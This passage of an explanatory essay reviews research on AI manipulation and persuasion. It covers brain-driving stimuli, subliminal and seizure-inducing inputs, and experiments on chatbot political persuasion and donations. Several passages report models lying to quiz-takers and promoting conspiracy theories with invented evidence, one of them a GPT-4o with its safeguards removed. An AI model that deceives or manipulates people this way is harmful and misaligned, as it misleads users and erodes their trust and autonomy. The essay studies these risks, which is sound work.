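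In the second game, people had to press a key when they saw a common shape and hold back when they saw a rare one. The adversary changed the order of the shapes, which raised the average number of mistakes in 350 rounds from 9.5 to 11.7. The third game tested trust. In each of ten rounds, the player received 20 units of money and could send some to a partner, who got three times that amount and decided how much to give back. An adversary trained to maximize its own earnings repaid generously at first, then gave back less, and returned nothing in the last round. Another adversary, trained to make the two players' earnings equal, left a smaller gap between them.

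None of this bypassed the players' ability to reason. They sensibly preferred the square that had paid more often when they tried it, but the adversary had rigged those results. It controlled every reward in a very simple setting with stakes of a few cents, yet players of the first game still chose the other square 30 per cent of the time. A shopping app controls far less of what Dana experiences. But the method needed no brain scans, only records of behaviour, which companies have plenty of.

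### Inputs designed to drive the brain

Other researchers have tried to influence brain activity itself. They show a person or animal many images or sentences, record the brain's response, and fit a model that predicts the response to each one. Then they search for new images or sentences that the model predicts will produce unusually high or low activity, and test the prediction on a real brain.

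*Neural population control via deep image synthesis* (Bashivan et al., 2019) used computer-made images to control neurons in monkeys' V4, an area in the middle of the visual system. The images looked like no natural object. According to Neuroscience News' *Artificial neural networks can be used to drive brain activity*, they raised the activity of the target neurons about 40 per cent above the level for natural images. For most of the neurons tested, the images could do this with little increase in the activity of surrounding neurons. But the model's predictions were only about 54 per cent accurate for the artificial images, compared with nearly 90 per cent for natural ones. This is a problem for any attempt to find bizarre inputs with extreme effects, because the search leads to the inputs whose effects the model predicts least accurately.

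Sentences can also be chosen to raise or lower brain activity. In *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models*, Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues (2024) scanned five people as they read 1,000 six-word sentences, then used the language model GPT2-XL to predict how strongly the brain's language areas would respond to other sentences. They searched about 1.8 million sentences and picked 250 predicted to produce a strong response and 250 predicted to produce a weak one. In three new people, the first set raised activity 85.7 per cent above the level for ordinary sentences, and the second lowered it by 97.5 per cent. A different scanning procedure with four more people gave a rise of 12.9 per cent and a fall of 56.6 per cent, so the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size.

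The sentences used make the result less eerie. Those chosen to raise activity included "Turin loves me not, nor will", and those chosen to lower it included "We were sitting on the couch". The language areas are more active when a sentence is surprising and slightly malformed. Readers understood the sentence about the couch with little activity in these areas, and it gave them no urge to act.

The amygdala, which is involved in emotion, sounds like a more useful target for a manipulator. In *NeuroVolve*, Chen, Jamison and colleagues (2025) generated images to raise or lower its activity and showed them to six new people, along with ordinary photographs their model had picked for the same purpose. The images meant to raise activity did so, but no more than the photographs. Most of these images showed faces with strong expressions, which advertisers have long used. The images meant to lower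 activity mainly showed buildings and vehicles, and the drop compared with neutral photographs was too small to rule out chance.

All of these results fall far short of making somebody do a chosen thing. The scans measure how active an area is, averaged over huge numbers of neurons, and the same level of activity can accompany many different thoughts. To open Dana's hand, particular neurons in the motor areas would have to fire in a particular order, and a picture can reach them only through the parts of her brain that work out what it is and whether to act on it. Doctors can make a finger twitch by holding a magnetic coil over the motor cortex, but the coil acts on the neurons physically, and a twitch is much simpler than signing a contract.

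### Subliminal messages, hypnosis and flashing screens

Some everyday inputs affect people without their agreement or awareness, but the best-known example was a fraud. In 1957 the market researcher James Vicary said he had raised popcorn and Coca-Cola sales at a cinema by flashing messages too brief to notice. He later admitted that he had too little data for the result to mean anything. Subliminal priming, in which a stimulus that people don't consciously notice affects their response to something else, does occur in the laboratory, but its effects on how people process the meaning of words often fade within a fraction of a second. Karremans, Stroebe and Claus (2006), in *Beyond Vicary's Fantasies*, flashed the name of a brand of iced tea and found that this made people more likely to choose that brand, but only if they were already thirsty.

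Hidden audio messages have been no more effective. In *Double-Blind Tests of Subliminal Self-Help Audiotapes*, Greenwald, Spangenberg and colleagues (1991) gave people tapes with hidden messages meant to improve either memory or self-esteem, and swapped the labels on half of them. The messages had no effect, but many people still thought they had improved in the way the label promised, whichever message the tape contained.

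Hypnosis can produce striking effects in the small minority of people who respond to it strongly, but it depends on their cooperation. In *Social Control in the Psychological Experiment* (1965), Orne and Evans asked hypnotised people to pick up a venomous snake, put a hand in acid and throw acid at an assistant, with hidden precautions to keep everyone safe. Five of the six hypnotised people did all three, as did all six people who were only pretending to be hypnotised. The pretenders had correctly assumed that the experimenters wouldn't let anyone get hurt. The experiment is therefore poor evidence for hypnotic control, though it is fairly good evidence that people will do apparently dangerous things for someone they trust.

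The clearest case of a screen overriding the will is a seizure set off by flashing light. This can happen to people with photosensitive epilepsy, roughly one person in 4,000. On 16 December 1997, an episode of the cartoon *Pokémon* in Japan showed red and blue flashes about twelve times a second for several seconds. Ambulances took 685 viewers to hospital, most of them children. Some had seizures, but many of the thousands who reported milder symptoms probably did so because they had heard about the others. In 2016 a Twitter user used a flashing image as a weapon, sending it to Kurt Eichenwald, an American journalist with epilepsy, who then had a seizure.

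Reasoning and willpower would not have protected these viewers. But a seizure is a breakdown of the brain's normal activity, and it is far easier to disrupt a complicated system than to steer it.

### Limits on information, chaos and differences between brains

One general argument against control through a screen is that too little information passes between the AI and the person. Coupé, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *Different Languages, Similar Encoding Efficiency*, measured how fast people read texts aloud in 17 languages and how much information each syllable carried. Speech conveyed about 39 bits a second on average, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Zheng and Meister (2025), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimated that human behaviour conveys even less, about 10 bits a second. For example, a fast typist hits around ten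 keys a second, and each letter of English carries about one bit because the surrounding text makes it easy to guess.

At these rates, an AI that talked with Dana for an hour every day for a year would receive about 13 million bits from her, or 1.6 megabytes, and send her about 6.4 megabytes. Her brain has roughly 100 trillion connections between neurons. Even if one bit were enough to describe each connection, the AI would need more than 7 million years of these daily conversations to learn them all.

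This rules out copying Dana's brain through a chat window, but manipulating her takes much less information. Her sister can predict her fairly well without knowing anything about her neurons. An AI can learn most of what it needs to know about people in general from other people, so it has to find out only how Dana differs from them. Images also avoid part of the limit, because the eye takes in vastly more data than speech conveys, but the AI would still be slow to find out how the images affected her.

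Chaos makes the task harder. A system is chaotic if tiny differences in its starting state grow into large ones, which is why nobody can forecast the weather on a given day three months ahead. London, Roth and colleagues (2010), in *Sensitivity to Perturbations in Vivo Implies High Noise and Suggests Rate Coding in Cortex*, estimated that one extra impulse from a neuron in a rat's cortex causes about 28 more in the neurons it connects to. A plan that depended on the exact state of Dana's neurons would soon fail. But she reliably stops at red lights whatever her individual neurons are doing, and an AI that watches her reactions can adjust to them. Chaos is therefore a strong argument against a sound that could control her, but only a weak one against an AI that influences her through advice over time.

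Brains also differ, so an input that works on one person may fail on another. Chen and colleagues generated images to excite particular visual areas in eight people, and the best images differed from person to person. For the area that responds to faces, the images tended to show young children for some people and groups of adults for another. Similarly, in the game with two squares, an adversary trained on people got a simple learning program to choose the target square only 55 per cent of the time, barely above the 50 per cent expected by chance.

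Despite these differences, some stimuli affect different people in similar ways. The sentences that Tuckute and colleagues chose worked on people whose brain data had not been used to train the model. *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (2025) also found that images designed to activate visual areas had consistent effects across people. The stimuli that work across people seem to be ordinary things to perceive, such as faces, places and odd sentences. Nobody has found a strange pattern that makes people in general do something specific.

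Those who take the threat seriously reply that an attacker doesn't need an input that works on everyone. If one person in 4,000 has photosensitive epilepsy, a product with 1.2 billion users reaches around 300,000 of them. There might also be an undiscovered weakness that only one person in a million has, and the same product would reach about 1,200 of those people. This is a good reply if the attacker wants to cause harm and doesn't care who suffers it, but a much weaker one if the attacker needs to affect a particular person, such as the head of an AI company, who probably won't have the weakness. Trying the input on everybody would also attract attention. The *Pokémon* episode was national news within hours, and the series went off the air for four months.

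### What brain and wrist devices can read and write

A device that reads the brain would ease the information problem, and one that writes to it might bypass the senses. Most brain-reading devices sold to consumers are headbands and headphones that use electroencephalography (EEG), which detects faint electrical activity through the scalp. They can track sleep and roughly estimate drowsiness or concentration. They can't read thoughts, because each sensor picks up the blurred activity of millions of neurons, along with noise from blinking and jaw clenching.

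In *MindPilot*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2026) connected EEG to an image generator, so that the brain's response to each image guided the choice of the next. Because live recording is slow and expensive, they did much of the work on a model that predicted EEG responses. The best model's predictions had a correlation of 0.34 with real recordings, and noise in the recordings would have limited even a very good model to around 0.39. They also tested the system on people, including in a task meant to change their emotions, but that task used participants' own ratings instead of EEG. A phone could collect such ratings without a headset, or record which images people linger over.

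Wristbands read signals more reliably, but those signals are less private. Meta's Neural Band, which went on sale in 2025 as the controller for a pair of smart glasses, senses the electrical signals that make the hand muscles move. It picks up commands that the wearer has already sent to their fingers, including commands for movements almost too small to see. It works on new users straight away because Meta trained it on data from thousands of people. This also suggests that differences between bodies are not much of a barrier to reading simple signals.

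Consumer brain devices do far more to record brain activity than to change it. Some sleep headbands play sounds timed to the wearer's brain waves, and some headsets pass a weak current through the forehead to treat depression. *Home-Based Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation Treatment for Major Depressive Disorder* (Woodham, Selvaraj and colleagues, 2024) reports a ten-week trial of one such headset, in which about 45 per cent of users recovered, compared with 22 per cent of those given a dummy device. The effect on mood was substantial, but it took weeks, and the current carried no message about what to think or do.

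The closest thing to a hand opening on command is the forearm strap in *PossessedHand* (Tamaki, Miyaki and Rekimoto, 2011), which moved people's fingers by passing current through their forearm muscles. The strap did not control their minds, since they could feel their fingers moving without having decided to move them.

Implants reach the neurons directly, but they require surgery. Neuralink's implant has about a thousand electrodes in the part of the brain that plans movement, and lets paralysed people move a cursor by trying to move their hands. Other implants turn attempted speech into text. These devices mainly record brain activity. Electrical stimulation inside the skull can produce effects that no screen has. In *Movement Intention After Parietal Cortex Stimulation in Humans* (2009), Desmurget, Reilly and colleagues stimulated the brains of patients during surgery. Some patients felt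 a strong wish to move a hand or foot, and with more current they believed they had moved it, although their muscles had stayed still.

Deep brain stimulation can change what someone likes. *A Case of Musical Preference for Johnny Cash Following Deep Brain Stimulation of the Nucleus Accumbens* (Mantione, Figee and Denys, 2014) describes a man who had electrodes implanted to treat severe obsessive-compulsive disorder. He had never cared much for music, but some months later he heard a Johnny Cash song on the radio and from then on listened to almost nothing else. When the stimulator's batteries ran down, he went back to his old favourites. His doctors had not intended this change, and they would not have known how to give him a taste for a different singer.

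## Experiments on how far one conversation changes opinions

The main experiments on AI persuasion use no electrodes or special images. People type back and forth with a chatbot that is trying to change their minds, usually about politics and for around ten minutes. A typical experiment has five steps:

1. Researchers recruit people through a website that pays them to take part in studies. Each person rates their agreement with a statement, such as that the minimum wage should go up, from 0 to 100.
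2. A computer assigns people at random to a treatment group or a control group.
3. People in the treatment group talk to a language model that has instructions to argue for one side. People in the control group chat about something neutral or have no conversation.
4. Everyone rates the same statement again.
5. The difference between the two groups' average final ratings, allowing for where people started, is the effect of the conversation.

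The procedure works just as well with a human persuader, so researchers can also use it to compare people with AI.

### Model size, training and instructions

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three of these experiments, with 76,977 adults in the UK. The experiments used 19 models, from some that would run on a laptop to GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which were among the most advanced in May 2025. The models argued for 707 positions, balanced between left and right. Participants could leave with full pay after two exchanges, but on average they stayed for seven, which took nine minutes. Conversations moved opinions by 9.4 points on average, and by 15.2 points among people who had disagreed at the start.

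Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that talking to an AI changed people's opinions more than reading an argument it wrote. Reading a 200-word argument by GPT-4.5 moved people by 6.9 points, and talking to the same model moved them by 3.6 points more than that. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) had found no clear advantage for interactive messages over a generic one, but it was a much smaller study.

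Bigger models were more persuasive, though not by much. The researchers measured size by the amount of computation that went into training, and each tenfold increase added about 1.6 points:

*extra points ≈ 1.59 × log₁₀(how many times more computation)*

A model with 100 times the computation of the largest ones would therefore shift opinions by about 3.2 points more. Doubling the 10.6-point effect of the best models through size alone would take almost five million times the computation. Extending a straight line that far is unreliable, but it shows how slowly persuasiveness grows with size.

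Among the commercial models, size didn't reliably predict persuasiveness. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 or Grok-3, which are both probably much larger. It also beat the August 2024 version by 3.5 points, although the two were probably the same size. They differed in post-training, the further training that shapes how a model behaves after it has learned from large amounts of text.

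The team then tried post-training aimed at persuasion. Training models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations made no clear difference. Reward modelling worked better. The researchers trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would shift someone's opinion. The chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies at every turn, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This added 2.3 points to the 7.3-point effect of two open models, which anyone can download and modify. The smaller one, Llama-3.1-8B, rose from about 6 points to 9, matching the older version of GPT-4o. For commercial models, the gain was only 0.6 points.

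This training is a mild version of what Barnes imagined, in which testers would hold 30 million conversations with an AI. It used about 0.2 per cent as many conversations and only chose among replies that the chatbot would have produced anyway, so it provides little evidence about what a far more expensive effort could do. But it suggests that a group without much money could build a chatbot about as persuasive as a leading company's.

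The instructions mattered too. Each model received one of eight sets, seven of them based on persuasion research. Telling the model to supply plenty of facts and evidence worked best, shifting opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for telling it only to be as persuasive as possible. Two techniques with a good reputation among researchers did worse than that basic instruction. One was moral reframing, or presenting a position in terms of the listener's own values. The other was deep canvassing, in which the persuader draws out and listens to someone's views before arguing.

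### Candidates and campaign advertisements

Most voters have a firm opinion about the candidates for president, while many people have none on most of 707 policy positions, which should make their views on those policies easier to change. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, had people talk to an AI that supported one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 US presidential election, the 2025 Canadian federal election or the 2025 Polish presidential election. In the American experiment, more than 2,000 adults rated their preference between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that the AI shifted their preferences "on the order of a couple of percentage points", which he said was not huge but substantially more than campaign advertisements usually achieve. The team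 found large effects when the AI discussed a Massachusetts ballot measure on legalising psychedelics, on which few people had long-held views.

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) directly compared chatbots with advertisements. In the first of two experiments, a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds increased the share of people who thought illegal immigrants should be eligible for lower, in-state college fees by 13.5 percentage points. Conversations with four chatbots increased it by an average of 20.3 points. On the minimum wage, the chatbots' effect was 13.6 points. A technical fault replaced the minimum wage video with a blank page, so the researchers used an earlier study to estimate its effect at 5.9 points.

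The chatbots took up much more of people's time than the video. A typical conversation lasted seven turns and included more than 600 words from the chatbot, so the video may well have persuaded more people per minute. The video can also reach people who would never agree to discuss immigration with a chatbot.

The second experiment used newer models, which always argued against the participant's existing view. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest average effect, at 18.7 percentage points, followed by GPT-5 (15.6), Gemini 3 (14.7) and Grok 4 (11.8). The margins of error overlap, but a Claude model ranked at the top and Grok at or near the bottom in both experiments, which covered seven models in all.

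### AI against human persuaders

Until recently, AI and people seemed about equally persuasive. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found a difference of 0.02 standard deviations in the AI's favour, well within the margin of error. If answers on a 0-to-100 scale had a standard deviation of 25, that would be half a point.

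The pooled studies mostly tested old technology. The search for studies ended in May 2025, the models went back to GPT-3, and seven of the twelve comparisons used a single written message instead of a conversation. The results also varied a lot between studies. Hölbling and colleagues tried to explain the variation by model, topic and format, and found that conversation favoured AI. But they also found GPT-3 more persuasive than GPT-4, which is hard to believe and probably comes from fitting five factors to twelve results, a risk they acknowledge.

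Most of these studies also compared AI with people who had no special skill or reason to try hard. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid human persuaders bonuses for success, and AI still did better. In *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4's messages with messages from professional political consultants. GPT-4's were about 2 to 3 points more persuasive overall, but the advantage appeared only when arguing for right-wing positions.

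The toughest human opponents so far appear in the experiments mentioned earlier in which AI beat champion debaters. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the November version of that work, report four studies with 6,923 participants. In three of them, a website connected each participant to a human or an AI, without telling them which, to discuss one of ten British policy questions. The control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. Several groups of people tried to match the AI:

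| Persuaders | Who they were | Preparation and rewards | Average shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | Paid survey participants | £10 bonus for the top tenth | 4.7 |
| 19 canvassers | Professionals with around 10,000 career conversations each | £140 an hour, a week's notice, prizes of up to £1,000 | 6.9 |
| 87 tournament winners | The best of 1,154 survey participants | About three hours of practice, prizes of up to £1,000 | 7.2 |
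| 56 debaters | At least semi-finalists in major international competitions, including four world champions | Choice of issues, about eight hours of paid research, prizes of up to £1,000 | 8.3 |
| 43 of the same debaters | As above | About eight more hours, with coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | Six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | Instructions to argue with information | About 13 |

During the coaching, debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. They could also see how far each of their own conversations had moved the other person, and what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages with about 50 per cent more factual claims, but they moved opinions by only one point more than before, which could have been chance.

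The length and speed of the AI's replies made a clearer difference. The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while the AI's averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero.

The debaters therefore wrote at about 34 words a minute, several times slower than speech. The website stopped them from pasting in prepared text or typing while they waited for a reply. These rules kept AI-written text out, but they also made the contest partly a test of typing speed. A spoken debate would remove much of that handicap, since a talking AI could speak only as fast as its listener could follow. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues didn't test speech, and they acknowledge that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better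 than the people they recruited.

Within these limits, the result is strong. The researchers estimated the ability of 275 individual persuaders, and the best of them, a coached debater, scored 9.9 points, 4 points below the AI. Among participants who began on the opposite side, 48 per cent ended up agreeing with the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent for the groups of human persuaders, though someone who started at 45 on the opinion scale could cross over with a small shift. AI would already have reached superpersuasion if persuasion consisted only of typing about policy with strangers and if no politician or salesperson could beat these debaters. But a lead of a few points over a debater is far from the "hypnotic" level on the five-level scale.

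### The donation test

The fourth study measured how much of a £1 bonus participants gave to Save the Children after a conversation with a human canvasser or with Claude Opus 4.6. The 18 canvassers came from AppcoUK, a fundraising firm that had collected £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. The AI had instructions to explain what individual donations achieve.

Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6p and Claude raised it by 21.3p, more than three times as much. Claude persuaded somewhat more people to donate, and those who donated gave more. Participants also rated Claude as more empathetic than the canvassers.

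This is better evidence than an opinion rating, since people gave up money they could have kept. However, the sum was tiny, they had received it as a bonus minutes earlier, and few people object to helping children. The canvassers were also working in an unfamiliar way, because canvassing usually happens face to face. An AI that can persuade people to give 21p might also be good at raising larger sums, but this experiment doesn't show whether it is. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave the participants another £1, and neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on how much they donated.

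### Whether information does the persuading

Both large British projects suggest that AI succeeds because it packs more factual claims into a conversation. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues counted 466,769 checkable claims and found that the instructions, models and training methods that produced more of them were generally more persuasive. Each extra claim went with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Differences in the number of claims accounted for 44 per cent of the explainable variation between versions of the chatbot.

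The experiment with the slowed-down AI supports this. The limits cut its claims from about 37 to about 12 per conversation and reduced its effect by 4.2 points. Participants also rated its arguments as weaker and said they had learned less. Their ratings for enjoyment and feeling understood fell about half as much.

Each extra claim seems to add less than the one before. At 0.3 points each, the 25 claims that the slower AI left out should have added 7.5 points, but they added only 4.2. If tripling the number of claims adds about 4 points, adding another 4 would take more than 100 claims in total. The full-speed AI already wrote about 1,800 words in a typical 14-minute conversation, so people were probably spending half their time reading. A more capable AI could choose its claims better, but it can't keep becoming more persuasive by writing more.

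The number of claims can't be the whole explanation, either. Judging by the reported increase, the coached debaters made only four or five claims per conversation, yet they were as persuasive as the slowed-down AI, which made 12. They must have used each claim better or persuaded people in some other way.

Chen, Kalla and Le compared a plain request to persuade with Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues' instructions to use information. The instructions seemed to help Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4, but they cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 percentage points to 11.0. Averaged across models, they brought no benefit. Because a computer assigned the instructions at random, this is good evidence that telling a model to use facts doesn't always make it more persuasive.

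The same team had an AI rate 4,790 conversations for their use of ten strategies. Heavy use of named sources and numbers had almost no connection with changes of opinion, while suggesting a concrete action, such as signing a petition, had the strongest. This analysis is much weaker evidence, because a chatbot is more likely to suggest a petition to someone it has already persuaded, and the researchers warn against reading the results as cause and effect. The ratings also measure something different from the British counts, since a reply can make many claims without citing any sources. The results probably mean that information is one good way to persuade, and the one that suits most of these models, but that GPT-5 used another that worked at least as well.

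When the AI made more claims, they were often less accurate. In the 2025 experiments, 81 per cent of its claims were broadly accurate, but telling the March version of GPT-4o to persuade people with information lowered its accuracy from 78 to 62 per cent. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues also used a statistical model to pick out the 500 conversations with the most persuasive combinations of AI model, training and instructions. These conversations moved opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points among people who had disagreed at the start, but nearly 30 per cent of the AI's claims in them were inaccurate.

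The errors look more like a by-product than the source of the effect. When the team told Llama-3.1-405B to make things up, it became slightly less accurate and no more persuasive. But errors didn't hurt persuasion much either. In the later studies, according to Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, participants whose partner had made a larger share of inaccurate claims were hardly more likely to think that the partner had lied. (Experiments in which an AI deliberately argues for a falsehood come in the next section.)

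### Personalisation

Many people worry that AI will use what it learns about individuals to persuade them. The best-known evidence for this comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025). People debated a human or GPT-4, and in some debates the opponent received basic facts about them, such as their age and politics. When GPT-4 had these facts, it was more persuasive than a human 64.4 per cent of the time, excluding ties. The paper also reports this as an 81.2 per cent increase in the odds of greater agreement, which sounds larger but is the same result (1.812 ÷ 2.812 = 0.644).

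That figure compares a personalised AI with a human opponent, so it includes any advantage GPT-4 had besides knowing about the person. Isolating the effect of personalisation requires comparing an AI that has information about the person with one that doesn't. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues did this in all three of their experiments. They gave some models the participant's starting opinion and the reasons for it, and trained others on conversations that came with details such as age, education and party. Personalisation added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5, and no method of personalising added more than a point.

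Argyle and colleagues also found that messages written for a particular reader were not clearly more persuasive than generic ones. Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues had GPT-4 write as if it belonged to the reader's own party, but this gave no reliable advantage overall. The impersonation may just have been poor, since readers identified the intended party only 46 per cent of the time.

These studies are good evidence that a short profile adds little, but weaker evidence about an assistant or companion app that has been talking with someone for a year. Dana's assistant could not have learned how she felt about the pictures of her late father from her age, education and political party. The comparison also understates how much AI adapts to people, because even the "non-personalised" chatbots could respond to what participants wrote. A profile may add so little because people say most of what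 matters in their first few messages.

### Why people argue back less against an AI

AI's advantage in persuasion may come partly from how people respond when they know they are talking to AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed matters of taste, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model argued against each person's view. Some people knew they were talking to a chatbot, while others thought they were talking to another participant. Those who knew it was a chatbot argued back less and changed their minds more.

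Tomaino thinks this is because people see little point in trying to convince a machine. Many participants in his pilot studies said an AI cannot really hold an opinion, or that its position is fixed. With a human, they would have defended their own view, which might have helped them notice flaws in the other side's.

If so, telling people that they are talking to AI might make them easier to persuade, which would defeat the purpose of a warning label. The effect may not extend to beliefs that people care about more. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* reports that an AI could weaken belief in conspiracy theories whether or not people recognised it as AI. AI also does not need this advantage to win, since it beat the debaters when participants had not been told which kind of partner they had. Still, the effect is a problem for Mercier's view that people are good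 at resisting influence. They may well have the defences he describes but not bother to use them against a chatbot.

### How long the effects last

A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants in the 2025 experiments had partly drifted back to their earlier opinions, but between 36 and 42 per cent of the original shift remained.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted their participants again five to ten months after the conversation, and 2,782 people from the three opinion studies replied. Among them, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, about a seventh of its original size. The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

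A lasting shift of 2 points from a 15-minute typed conversation is impressive in that it suggests people weren't just telling the researchers what they wanted to hear. But it's a weak influence for anyone who needs people to act months later, unless the AI can keep talking to them.

### Paid attention and stated opinions

Researchers paid almost everyone in these experiments for their attention. In the contests with human experts, participants earned about £12 an hour for reading long messages about British policy and replying to them. Outside an experiment, they could close the chat window or never open it. Ethan Porter, who studies disinformation at George Washington University and wasn't involved in the research, told The Spokesman-Review that "it's going to be very hard to persuade people even to engage" with such chatbots. These experiments provide a very good measure of one term in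 the population formula from the first section, the effect on people who are exposed, but almost no information about another, the share of people exposed.

The experiments could also understate the effect. Participants in the election experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), which may have made them more guarded. An assistant that slipped an opinion into advice about a boiler would meet less resistance. It would also have a relationship with the user, whereas participants had no history with the persuaders in these experiments. But each participant heard from only one side, while a voter in a real campaign might hear from two chatbots whose effects cancelled out.

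Apart from the donations, the experiments mostly measured stated opinions. Moving a slider from 40 to 53 has no consequences for the participant, who may vote and spend exactly as before. Even the donation test asked for something most people would be happy to do, so none of these experiments came close to testing control over a mind.

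## Experiments on false beliefs, bad decisions and real actions

People can reasonably disagree about the minimum wage, so a chatbot that changes someone's mind about it hasn't necessarily misled them. Manipulation is easier to recognise when the belief is plainly false or the choice plainly bad for the person making it. Several teams have therefore tested whether AI can talk people into conspiracy theories, wrong answers that cost them money, and products that don't suit them.

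### Conspiracy theories, for and against

Early research on conspiracy theories had an encouraging result: talking to an AI reduced people's belief in them. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), more than 2,000 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence over three rounds of conversation. Belief fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the drop had not faded two months later, whereas most of the shifts in political opinion in the previous section had faded within a month. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) has since applied the idea to conspiracy theories that are still taking shape.

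The same ability might work in the other direction. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and an AI then argued for or against it. An automated fact-check rated 91 per cent of these theories false and 2 per cent true.

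The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o with nearly all its safeguards removed. It raised belief by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against, a difference that could be due to chance. The safeguards made almost no difference. With them in place, the ordinary GPT-4o raised belief by 11.9 points and lowered it by 12.9, and it tried to promote the theory in 97 per cent of the conversations in which it was instructed to.

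The last experiment used newer models, with permission to invent evidence:

| Model told to promote the theory | Change in belief (points) | Conversations in which it complied | Claims that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | 97% | 41% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | 94% | 82% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | 88% | 89% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | 21% | 4% |

Claude, Grok and Gemini lowered belief in the theories by 17 to 25 points when they argued against them. Claude and Grok were slightly better at promoting the theories than at debunking them, and Gemini was better at debunking, so arguing for the truth was not consistently more effective on average. Claude changed people's beliefs at least as much as Grok and Gemini did while lying about half as often, which fits the earlier evidence that false claims are not what makes AI persuasive.

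Arguing for the truth had a larger effect in two other respects. In the first experiment, 16 per cent of the people who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7 per cent of those who heard the case for it. In the last experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post about the theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they would be to share it. After hearing the case against, the share who would post in the theory's favour fell by 23.9 percentage points. After hearing the case for, it rose by 8.8 points at most, and no model's increase was clearly more than chance. Nobody actually posted anything, but the result is consistent with Mercier's view that people can hold an odd belief without acting on it much.

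All the participants started out undecided, and committed sceptics would presumably be harder to persuade. Participants with more trust in AI shifted further in both directions, while frequent AI users shifted less. Age and politics made no reliable difference.

### Paid to get the answer right

People lose nothing by believing a conspiracy theory for a few minutes. Liu and colleagues, whose study in the previous section found an AI more persuasive than paid humans, gave participants a financial reason to resist being misled. Participants took a quiz of ten two-choice questions and earned money for right answers. A human or Claude 3.5 Sonnet chatted with them about each question, arguing for the right answer about half the time and the wrong one the rest.

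People who took the quiz alone got 70.2 per cent of the answers right. Those who heard Claude argue for the right answers got 82.4 per cent, and those who heard it argue for the wrong ones got 55.1 per cent, not far above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Human persuaders raised accuracy by 7.8 points when they argued for the right answers and lowered it by the same amount when they argued for the wrong ones. In a second experiment, the Chinese model DeepSeek v3 lowered accuracy by 17.5 points.

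Claude's lies seem to have had a bigger effect than its honest advice (15.1 points against 12.2), but people who already get 70 per cent right have much more room to get worse than to improve. In net terms, Claude's honest advice removed about 41 per cent of the mistakes people would have made alone, while its dishonest advice spoiled about 22 per cent of the answers they would have got right. By this measure, honest advice had a considerably larger effect, probably because many participants knew some of the answers.

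Participants also learned to distrust the AI. On the first question, they followed Claude about 13 points more often than they followed human persuaders, but this lead shrank by roughly a point with each question. Nearly all the decline was on questions where Claude argued for the wrong answer. The researchers counted people as having caught Claude in a lie if they stayed at least 80 per cent confident of the right answer while it argued against it. After that, people followed its advice 60.5 per cent of the time, down from 72.6 per cent. Catching a human persuader in a lie made no difference to how often people followed humans. The researchers didn't randomly assign people to catch a lie, so those who caught one may simply have known more, but then they should have followed humans less often too.

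This is somewhat reassuring about an AI that lies constantly, but not about the trusted assistant described earlier, which would need to lie to Dana only once.

### Advice with a hidden goal

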